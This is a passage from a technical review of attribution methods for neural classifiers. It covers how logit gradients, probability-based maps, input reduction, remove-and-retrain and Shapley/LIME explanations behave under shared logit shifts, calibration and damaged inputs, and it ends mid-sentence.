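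Further training would not remove the shift, because the loss doesn't depend on it and so provides no gradient to reduce it. Someone could therefore upload an altered network to a public repository without the change being detectable from its outputs. In the well-known case of a classifier that recognizes horses by a watermark in the photographs, a heatmap that highlights the watermark is correct. A heatmap that highlights the corner here is misleading, because the corner plays no special part in VGG19's decisions.

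### Why do logit gradients usually look sensible?

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it's puzzling that in practice they often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proposed that the logits contain an implicit model of the data. One can define a joint probability density for images and classes as

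p(x, class k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax. If all classes are equally common, z_k(x) is the logarithm of the density of images of class k, apart from a constant, and its gradient shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of the class. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies all these densities by exp(g(x)). This changes how likely the image is, but not which class is most likely given the image. Training a classifier only constrains the second of these, so the first is free to vary.

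They hypothesized that gradients look sensible when the implicit density is close to the real one. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network also had a *score-matching* objective, which pushes the gradient of the log-density towards that of the real data. In effect, this favors placing training images near peaks of the density. A second network had the opposite objective (anti-score-matching), and a third had a plain penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by raising a class's logit, much as Simonyan and colleagues had, and checked how often an independent classifier recognized the intended class.

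| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They also replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy survived. Score-matching and the gradient penalty did best, and anti-score-matching did worst. Because some of these networks might simply tolerate damage better, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the ordinary network alone, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose the pixels. The gradients of the score-matched and penalized networks were better guides to the ordinary network's behaviour than its own gradients were. This is odd if a logit gradient describes the network it comes from, but less so if it mainly describes the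 data. (Tests that delete pixels and record the logit have a related weakness, since they measure changes in the implicit density.)

The experiments support a link between the density and the quality of the gradients, but they don't show that it explains ordinary networks. The ordinary network's implicit density was poor, and was higher for noisy images than for real ones. The gradient penalty, which isn't designed to improve the density, beat score-matching on generated images and reduced accuracy less, so smoothness may explain much of the improvement. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, later gave a different explanation for models trained to be robust. They argued that these models' gradients look meaningful because the models respond less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes from one realistic image to another. Srinivas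 and Fleuret left open why ordinary training would align the implicit density with the data.

### Do ordinarily trained networks have this problem?

The dramatic demonstrations all use networks that researchers altered on purpose. Lerma and Lucas say only that the problem could conceivably arise unintentionally, and there is good reason to doubt that ordinary training produces a large shift in the last layer.

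The gradient of the loss with respect to logit z_k is p_k minus 1 for the correct class, and p_k for every other class. These gradients sum to zero, so gradient descent never changes the sum of the weights that connect a given unit in the second-to-last layer to all the classes. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived this in *Neural Mechanics* as one of several conservation laws, and showed that weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, makes the sum decay exponentially towards zero. Their predictions matched the measured sums almost perfectly in a VGG-16 network trained for 100 epochs.

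With 1,000 classes and independent random initial weights, the average weight from one unit also starts small, typically about 3% of the size of a single weight. If the average were exactly zero (for the bias terms too), each logit would equal its difference from the mean logit, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. This argument has gaps, because optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, don't conserve the sum of the weights. Large activations could also magnify any sum that remains.

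Some heatmaps of ordinary networks also suggest this. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) took a VGG-16 fine-tuned to recognize 200 bird species and subtracted the average map of the other 199 classes from each logit-based Grad-CAM map. The maps hardly changed. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) replicated this result in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Both papers attribute it to the large number of classes, which makes the average small. But averaging would not shrink a shift shared by all classes, so the subtraction would have removed it. The original maps therefore probably contained little of it, though the evidence is only a visual comparison of a few bird photographs.

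The best evidence on the other side comes from Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*. They froze image networks and trained only a new final layer. To show the effect of a shift shared by all the logits, they constructed two final layers with identical predictions and scored their heatmaps by how much of the positive attribution fell on the correct picture in a grid of several. One scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%. They also compared final layers trained normally with either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and penalizes a shared upward shift. Binary cross-entropy gave more class-specific heatmaps across many networks and explanation methods.

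Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that shift-invariance is the cause. The result is solid, but the conservation law is a reason to consider another explanation as well. Binary cross-entropy also trains each logit to indicate whether its class is present, instead of only ranking it against the others. Subtracting the average weight vector from a layer trained with cross-entropy, then redrawing its heatmaps, would help separate the two explanations. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) draws the heatmap from a separate sigmoid branch, while the softmax layer still makes the prediction. This removes the shift, but the heatmap then describes a branch that doesn't make the prediction.

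The shift can also matter without an attacker when the explanation is part of the training objective. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, wanted image classifiers to rely less on the background. One network they tested told waterbirds from landbirds with 98% accuracy, but only 41% when the birds appeared against the wrong background. If the training penalizes background regions in a logit-based heatmap, the network can reduce the penalty by shifting all the class heatmaps together, without relying less on the background. They therefore penalized differences between class heatmaps instead.

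A more common problem in ordinary networks is that a class's logit includes evidence shared with its closest rivals. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross probabilities of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for albatross. The logit-based maps for both species highlighted the bird. When Wang and Wang blurred the pixels that the albatross map marked as negative, the probability of albatross fell below 0.05 instead of rising. The bird's features supported both species, but favored the fulmar.

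### Logits or probabilities?

Published advice on using logits conflicts. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended them because contributions to a probability shrink. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also uses logits for language models, where the softmax gradient vanishes for confident next-token predictions, but acknowledges that stopping at the logit makes the method miss components that suppress an answer. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients at all or, failing that, recommend using them only on networks trained with score-matching or a gradient penalty.

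In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities. Part of their argument concerns the training loss. When c is the correct class, the loss is L = −log p_c, so p_c = exp(−L) and

∂p_c/∂x = −p_c · ∂L/∂x

The gradient of this one probability therefore captures the whole effect of x on the loss, up to a factor. (The paper prints exp(L) here, but this sign error doesn't affect the argument.) Getting the same information from logits would require the gradients of all of them. Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that take the gradient at a single point, where it may have vanished. Integrated gradients and other path methods are less affected by vanishing gradients.

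They also suggest the log-probability as a third option, but in their example, using it instead of the probability made almost no visible difference to Grad-CAM. This is expected because the two scores' gradient maps for a single image differ only in scale. The change did affect a path method, where the ratio of the two gradients varies along the path.

Users may not know which score they are explaining. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in the widely used PyTorch library usually leave out the final softmax. Popular explanation tools therefore often apply integrated gradients to logits, although its inventors defined it for probabilities. The choice can affect the results considerably. When *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaced the probability with the raw logit in a new path method, the faithfulness score got worse in all nine combinations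 of dataset and classifier, by 0.129 on average, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. One possible reason for the worse scores is that the softmax suppresses noisy gradients on the flat part of the path, as Miglani and colleagues described.

Using probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid ripple ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε for each pixel. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Unlike the shared shift, the ripple alters the probabilities, but too little to notice. Methods that remove a feature are much less vulnerable to the ripple than methods that take a gradient, because the ripple can change the difference between two losses by at most 2ε.

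### A probability map is a sum of logit-map differences

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proved a theorem that connects the two kinds of Grad-CAM map. Write E_k for the map based on the logit of class k, before Grad-CAM discards the negative values. As the softmax derivative implies, the gradient of p_c is a weighted sum of the gradients of the differences z_c − z_k. Grad-CAM averages gradients and multiplies them by activations, and both operations preserve sums, so the probability-based map is

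E_prob = p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (E_c − E_k)

When a map explains the probability, any pattern that a shared shift adds to every E_k cancels in each difference, and so does evidence shared with a strong rival class. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit-based map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer, but the probability-based map doesn't. However, the weights p_k all shrink towards zero as the model grows confident, and the probability-based map can then fail. On a photograph that a ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the logit-based map highlighted the animal and the probability-based map didn't.

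Cai's compromise is to explain the sum z_c + log p_c, whose map is

E_c + Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (E_c − E_k)

This map doesn't vanish, but it still contains the raw logit map E_c, including any shift shared by all the logits. In the network with 4s added to every logit, the sky would still get a gradient of 4. For a very confident prediction, the second term disappears, leaving only the raw logit map.

### What logit differences and log-odds cost

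The simplest way to get rid of the shift is to subtract one logit from another, since (z_c + g) − (z_r + g) = z_c − z_r. The log-odds do something similar with all the rivals at once. Dividing p_c by the sum of the other probabilities gives

log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k)

Adding g to every logit adds g to both terms on the right, and it cancels. The gradient is

∇z_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k · ∇z_k, where α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

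The weights α_k always sum to one, so this gradient doesn't shrink just because p_c approaches one. It is the probability gradient without the factor p_c(1 − p_c). Wang and Wang call it the *weighted contrast*. For the axolotl, it would keep the cancellation in Cai's formula without the factor that made the map vanish. Software should compute it from the logits, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability that close to one to exactly 1.

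Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They drew a Grad-CAM map for that second class, blurred either the negative or the positive pixels, and measured the second class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. A good map should raise the share when only positive pixels remain and lower it when only negative ones do. These are the results for birds:

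| Map for the second class | Share before blurring | Only positive pixels kept | Only negative pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.418 |
| Weighted contrast, Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.776 | 0.137 |
| Logit, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.402 |
| Weighted contrast, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.759 | 0.199 |

The logit-based map barely distinguishes evidence for the second class from evidence against it. The comparison favours the weighted contrast, though, because the share depends only on the difference between the top two logits. Wang and Wang found logit-based maps better at locating the object, so a logit can still be the better choice for someone who only wants to locate the bird.

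A logit difference requires the user to choose a rival, and the explanation answers only the question of why the model preferred one class to that rival. If the user always picks the strongest rival, the maps for the top two classes are exact opposites and contain nothing about the third. Setpal and Liu's solution is to keep the differences with every rival. Their maps add up to the logit differences, which together determine the probability exactly:

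p_c = 1 / Σ_k exp(−(z_c − z_k))

For 1,000 classes, however, this means 999 maps for each explanation.

Subtracting the mean over all classes avoids having to choose a rival class. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, noted that an input that contributes equally to every logit has no effect on the softmax, and proposed subtracting the mean weight. Shrikumar and colleagues later did the same with the contributions. But the mean counts an implausible rival as much as a close one, which is why subtracting it hardly changed the bird maps.

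The log-odds give close rivals more weight, but combine all rivals into a single number. For the first cat photograph, dog gets a weight of 0.731 and fox 0.269, and the gradients for whiskers and ears are 2.27 and 1. These gradients don't show that whiskers count for more against fox than against dog. The weights also differ between photographs, so an average over many photographs mixes comparisons with different rivals. The weights depend on temperature too. At T = 2, dog's weight falls to 0.622 and the ratio of the whiskers gradient to the ears gradient rises from 2.27 to 2.38, while for the difference between the cat and dog logits the ratio stays at 2. A classifier with only two classes and a single output avoids these problems, because its one logit is already a difference.

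## What happens when a model stays confident on damaged inputs?

Removal methods depend on what a model outputs for a damaged input, such as a photograph with a grey square over an animal's whiskers or a sentence with a word missing. Ordinary training gives little reason to expect this output to be meaningful, whether the researcher records a probability or a logit.

### Off-distribution inputs

A network normally trains only on intact inputs, so its loss doesn't favor any particular answer to a damaged one. A damaged photograph is an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for it is a by-product of what the network learned from intact ones. The softmax makes this worse because a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes can only indicate that too much of the image is missing by giving all three similar probabilities, and nothing in its training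 teaches it to do so.

If a model stays confident when a feature is covered, the feature looks unimportant. Suppose a photograph gets a cat probability of 0.94, and only 60% of similar photographs with the whiskers covered show cats. A model that is calibrated on covered photographs would drop to about 0.60, so the whiskers would get an importance of 0.34. If the model stays at 0.93, they get only 0.01. The whiskers can also get too much importance, when the grey square covering them looks like evidence for another class and the cat probability drops sharply for reasons unrelated to whiskers.

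### Reducing a question to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how far confidence can fail to fall. Their procedure, *input reduction*, deletes the words that seem not to matter:

1. Score each word by how much the probability of the model's original answer drops without it. (They estimated this from the gradient, which picked the same words as actually deleting each one.)
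2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping before the answer changes.

To find the shortest possible inputs, they also explored up to five candidate deletions at each step instead of only the lowest-scoring one.

The researchers used three datasets. SQuAD asks questions about a paragraph, VQA asks questions about an image, and SNLI asks whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or hypothesis, and on average could cut it to 2.3 words in SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 in SNLI without changing the model's answer. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

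Crowd workers did much worse on most of the shortened inputs. The last column of the table shows their accuracy after Feng and colleagues retrained the models, as described below.

| Human accuracy (%) | Original | Shortened | Shortened, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
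| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Workers also had little preference between these inputs and ones shortened at random, except on VQA, where they chose the model's version 62% of the time.

The procedure searches for shortened inputs that keep the model confident, so it shows that such inputs exist but not that they are typical. The importance scores also change from step to step. In one example, "advertisement" is the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. A heatmap of the full question can therefore look sensible even though the final shortened version is nonsense.

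As a remedy, they continued training each model to give the correct answer a high probability on normal inputs and to have high *entropy* on shortened ones. Entropy is largest when every answer is equally probable. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed (from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD), while the average length of the shortened inputs rose to 5.0 words on SQuAD, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this benefit.

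### Did the explanation fail, or did the model?

In another SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers practise at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford before the Super Bowl. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model answers "Stanford University", and input reduction deletes "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody could answer the question, but the model's confidence in where the answer begins rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

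The explanation may miss something the model uses, or it may correctly show that the model needs very little of the input, perhaps because "practice" in the question matches "practiced" in the sentence about Stanford. Feng and colleagues favour the second reading here and attribute the problem to the model, not the explanation method.

The confidence figures fit a model that ignores the team's name, but they also fit one that reads the name and answers Stanford only by default when it is missing. A better test would be to change "Broncos" to "Panthers", which keeps the question intact. If the model still answers Stanford, it ignores the name and the explanation is right. If it switches to San Jose State, it does read the name, and deleting the name failed to reveal this.

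Some evidence from SNLI supports the second reading. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The shortened inputs therefore probably contain patterns in the dataset that both models learned, and are not just quirks of one network. Other researchers had already found that a model can do well on SNLI without seeing the premises.

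### Counting neighbours instead of reading confidence

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, kept leave-one-out but replaced confidence with a measure called *conformity*. They stored the activations of every training example at several layers. For a new sentence, they found the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and calculated conformity as the share that belonged to the predicted class. A word's importance is the drop in conformity when the word is deleted. Predicting by nearest neighbours was about as accurate as using the softmax (86.6% against 86.7% for one model on SST, a set of film reviews).

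Explanations based on conformity were sparser than those based on confidence. In reviews averaging 20 words, they highlighted an average of 3.65 words, compared with 5.79 for confidence. They also handled context better. In 66 positive reviews with phrases like "terribly wonderful", the average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 with conformity and 1.68 with confidence, where 1 is the most negative word.

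On SNLI, conformity gave higher ranks than confidence did to words known to give away the label. "No", which is common in contradictions, had an average importance rank of 2.5 with conformity and 5.7 with confidence. "Nobody" ranked first with both.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that confidence reacts too much to irrelevant words, whereas Feng and colleagues had shown that it reacts too little to essential ones. Both can be true of the same model. But sparser maps that agree with human intuition aren't necessarily more faithful, and these maps explain a vote among neighbours, which is not how the original classifier decides. Conformity can also saturate, because it can't rise further once all the neighbours agree, and deleting one of several redundant words may not lower it. Wallace and colleagues found that reviews expressing the same sentiment in several ways sometimes got no highlights.

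They also tried temperature scaling, which didn't improve the explanations. This is no surprise on a two-class task such as SST, where a single temperature can't change the ranking of single deletions.

### Five percent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked 95% of the pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the pixels that best preserved the network's confidence in its prediction. Three networks were on average slightly more confident on the masked images than on the full photographs, by 0.012 to 0.035. Four people who tried to classify such images were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

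Is this a calibration problem, or do the remaining pixels really identify the class? Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the remaining pixels to find out. These are the results for one architecture:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 92.5% |
| Full photographs | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Full photographs | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
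| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% |

They conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals, which supports the reading that the model needs very little. But the pixels were selected using the first network's prediction for the full photograph, so their positions could reveal the answer. Random pixels don't have this problem, and a network trained on them still gets half the photographs right. Very few pixels therefore do contain real information, but probably less than the 92.5% accuracy suggests.

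The selected pixels also transferred poorly between networks trained on full photographs. One network classified its own selection with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same architecture reached only 25.8% on those pixels. An explanation built from these pixels therefore describes one particular network rather than the task. Combining several networks increased the number of pixels required.

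### Black patches that look like crossword puzzles

Carter and colleagues searched for damage that leaves a prediction intact. Damage chosen without such a search often changes the prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this *missingness bias*. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the image black, the predictions bore little relation to the original class. Other fill colours gave similar results, and blurring reduced the bias but left some of the hidden content visible.

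The bias badly damaged the explanations from LIME, which blanks out random regions of an image and fits a linear model to the output. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, fitting it to the logit of the predicted class. For the ResNet, the regions it ranked most important under different colours overlapped barely more than random selections would. Switching from probabilities to logits therefore doesn't solve this problem.

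A *vision transformer* can avoid this problem because it cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, so a researcher can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that when patches were left out, the model mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also shows several examples in which a ResNet-50 misclassifies masked images that vision transformers get right.

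Jain and colleagues count a prediction that survives heavy damage to the input as a success, while Feng and Carter count it as a pathology. Which it is depends on whether the remaining input supports the answer. Jain and colleagues have some evidence that it did. When they removed the regions that LIME had marked as important for the transformer, its predictions changed much faster than when they removed random ones, so the transformer wasn't just repeating its answer regardless of the input.

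### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to off-distribution inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and on these inputs it partly reflects the random initial weights and the designer's choices instead. They are unconvinced by the common objection that we can't tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the output to change. For one trained model, they consider the cause clear, since someone replaced the features and the output changed.

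They give the example of a language model that someone trains to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the researcher replaces the word with a special token that marks a gap. Every explanation then depends on the output for that token, which never appeared in training, so the data did not determine it. (A similar concern applies inside a network when researchers corrupt its input with noise before patching activations.)

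The choice of replacement affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, in five ways. Hiding the words from the model's attention or replacing them with the gap token usually reduced accuracy the least. Replacing them with zeros left accuracy up to 10 points lower.

Their main remedy is to add a damaged copy of each training example, with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 0.7 points and raised it on damaged ones by up to 22.9 points.

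Training a model on damaged inputs with their real labels is nearly the opposite of what Feng and colleagues did, since they trained for uncertainty on shortened inputs. Suppose 90% of hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions. Given only that word, a model trained with real labels should learn to answer "contradiction" with a probability near 0.9. Training for entropy pushes the model towards one third for each answer, regardless of how strongly the word predicts the label. The first approach seems better if we want importance scores that reflect the evidence, while the second may be safer if we want a model to have low confidence on fragments.

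Hase and colleagues' results also help to separate the two readings of high confidence. They searched at random for small sets of words that kept BERT confident in its original prediction. On SNLI, the best sets gave a confidence 1.5 points higher than the full input with ordinary models, but 15.4 points lower with models trained on damaged copies. Much of the ordinary models' confidence in fragments therefore came from never having trained on any. On four other datasets the same comparison changed by less than 5 points, so there the models seem to need few words even after such training. (In those four, the question or claim always stayed intact, and only the accompanying document lost words.)

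### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took retraining further in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using it to compare explanation methods. In their test, *remove-and-retrain* (ROAR), they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking was good, the new networks' accuracy should fall sharply.

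When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images and not from lost information. This is a strong case for retraining. With retraining, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, though two methods that combine many noisy gradients did better.

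One objection to retraining is that it produces a different network from the one we wanted to explain. Suppose a cat classifier uses only whiskers, although ears would work just as well. If we remove the whiskers from every photograph and retrain, the new network learns to use ears and is as accurate as before. By this test, the whiskers would be unimportant, even though the original network used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different and that redundant features can hide each other's importance. They suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy as a larger share of the input is removed. Such a fall shows when a whole group of redundant features has gone, but not which of them the original network used.

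This makes ROAR better at measuring what information the data contains than what a particular model relies on. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a map's shape also affects its score. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. One reason is that ROAR removes connected areas when a map is blurred, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy after a random 90% of pixels were removed, but only 5% after a single random rectangle of the same size was removed.

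Hase and colleagues recommend training one network on damaged inputs, then both using and explaining that network. This avoids the objection about a different model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

### Fewer frames, similar confidence

Most of these experiments used small text models or image classifiers from before 2022. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested a more recent model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. Cutting the frames from 18 to 6 lowered the model's stated confidence by only 3.3%, from 0.832 to 0.804. In a separate run that measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, the average top probability rose by 0.6%. Ortiz concludes that the model fails to detect when its evidence is insufficient.

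That conclusion is too strong if it rests on the frame cut alone. Removing two thirds of the frames doesn't necessarily remove two thirds of the evidence, since neighbouring frames often show much the same thing, as Ortiz acknowledges. Stated confidence fell by only about 3 points, but accuracy in the same run fell by only about 4, which is close to what a calibrated model would do. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 9.0% with all the frames and 8.8% with six.

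Ortiz also showed the model six frames from only the first or second half of each video, which is more likely to remove something essential. These are the results for the answer-letter probabilities:

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average top probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 points |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 points |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 points |
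| 6, second half | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 points |

The fairest comparison is between the rows with six frames. Taking all six frames from the first half of the video instead of the whole video lowers accuracy by 4.0 points but the top probability by only 1.5. An explanation based on this probability would understate how much the second half matters, though not nearly as badly as in the Tesla example. Four points is only about 12 questions out of 300, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

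## Does poor calibration distort Shapley values, LIME and feature removal?

Covering one patch at a time damages a photograph only lightly. Shapley values and LIME, two of the most popular explanation methods, also use photographs with half or nearly all of the patches missing, and may need hundreds or thousands of them for one explanation. The results of both methods therefore depend on how the model's confidence falls as more patches are removed.

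### How Shapley values and LIME combine removals

With d features, the Shapley value of feature i (its average effect over all orders of adding them) is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The features' values add up to the output for the full input minus the output for an empty one. An image cut into 16 patches has 32,768 such sets for each patch, so software usually uses a random sample of them.

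LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) chooses the coefficients w of its additive model to minimise

Σ_S π(S) · (u(S) − w_0 − Σ_{i in S} w_i)²

where π(S) gives more weight to inputs that are closer to the original. The coefficient w_i is the importance of feature i. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) describes both methods as local linear fits that differ in π. KernelSHAP uses the particular π for which the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In either method each attribution is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, so errors in the outputs pass straight into it.

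### The two-feature model at two temperatures

Suppose the model with log-odds of 4A + 2B is overconfident, and setting T = 2 corrects its probabilities without changing any of its decisions. The table gives the attributions for A and B, using a version of LIME that halves an input's weight for each missing feature.

| Method | T = 1 | Ratio | T = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | 0.117 and 0.016 | 7.5:1 | 0.222 and 0.072 | 3.1:1 |
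| LIME | 0.238 and 0.137 | 1.7:1 | 0.275 and 0.125 | 2.2:1 |
| Shapley value | 0.299 and 0.198 | 1.5:1 | 0.301 and 0.151 | 2.0:1 |

A's Shapley value hardly changes, but B's falls by about a quarter. At T = 1, B alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, so it gets a lot of credit in the order where it comes first. At T = 2, B alone raises the probability only to 0.73.

The match with the model's own 2:1 weights at T = 2 is partly coincidence. At T = 3 the Shapley ratio is 2.04:1, and LIME doesn't give 2:1 at either temperature in the table. Calibration corrects the probabilities but doesn't make them additive. Log-odds are the better choice for recovering the weights, because all three methods give 2:1 on that scale at any temperature.

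### When can the order change?

A comes out ahead of B in every cell of that table. To see why, subtract one Shapley value from another. The terms can be regrouped as

φ_i − φ_j = Σ_S c_S · (u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S ∪ {j}))

where S now runs over the sets that contain neither feature and every c_S is positive. In an additive two-class model, if i adds more to the log-odds than j does, then S ∪ {i} has a higher probability than S ∪ {j} for every S. No temperature can reverse any of these comparisons, so the order survives. It would survive even if the temperature depended on how many features are missing, because both inputs in each comparison have the same number missing. (This applies to signed values. If some features count against the class, a ranking by absolute size can still change.)

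Interactions between features remove this protection. Take log-odds of A + C + 4BC, where B matters only if C is present:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the log-odds, T = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value of the probability, T = 1 | 0.142 | 0.083 |
| Shapley value of the probability, T = 2 | 0.089 | 0.124 |

A ranks above B at T = 1 because much of B's effect is lost near a probability of one, but the order reverses at T = 2. With three or more classes, changing T can swap the ranking of two features even when each is removed on its own, as happened with the covered ears and tail in the cat photograph. Real image classifiers have both many classes and interactions between features, so recalibration can reorder the features in their explanations, though how often it does is an empirical question.

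### Information, baseline bias and calibration error

Decker and colleagues worked out how calibration affects *global* explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They define the *predictive power* of a set of features S as the amount by which those features lower the average cross-entropy loss, compared with an input where everything is missing. They prove that

predictive power of S = baseline bias + information in the output − calibration error

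The *baseline bias* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class frequencies and the model's prediction for an empty input. It is zero if the two match. The *information* is the mutual information between the model's output and the true label, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the label. The *calibration error* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class frequencies among inputs that receive a given output and that output. If the model is perfectly calibrated on every incomplete input, including the empty one, the bias and the calibration error are zero and only the information remains.

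Suppose two classes are equally common and a model's confidence is always 0.9, however little input it gets. The model always picks the same class when the input is empty, and picks each class equally often on other inputs. Its baseline bias is 0.511.

| | Empty input | Without feature i | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Information | 0 | 0.020 | 0.193 |
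| Calibration error | 0.511 | 0.311 | 0.044 |
| Predictive power | 0 | 0.220 | 0.659 |

Removing feature i lowers the predictive power by about 0.44. Only 0.17 of this is lost information, and the other 0.27 is the rise in calibration error.

Decker and colleagues conclude that calibration error undermines predictive power. That is correct for any one set of features, but an importance score compares two sets. The baseline bias is the same for both, so it cancels, and a constant calibration error would cancel too. A change in calibration error between the two sets distorts the score. If the error grows as features are removed, the method overstates their importance.

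The opposite happens in a local explanation, which describes one prediction. If removing feature i leaves the model's confidence at 0.9, the feature gets an importance of zero. The same overconfidence can therefore make a feature look too important in a global explanation based on loss and unimportant in a local one based on probability.

The theorem as printed requires the model to give the same prediction for every empty input. It does when black pixels or average values replace everything, but not when the image is blurred, because blurred photographs still differ. With blurring, we would also have to subtract the information left in the blurred version.

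### How far off can one explanation be?

For local explanations, Decker and colleagues compare the actual attributions φ with the attributions φ* that a perfectly calibrated model would give. Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

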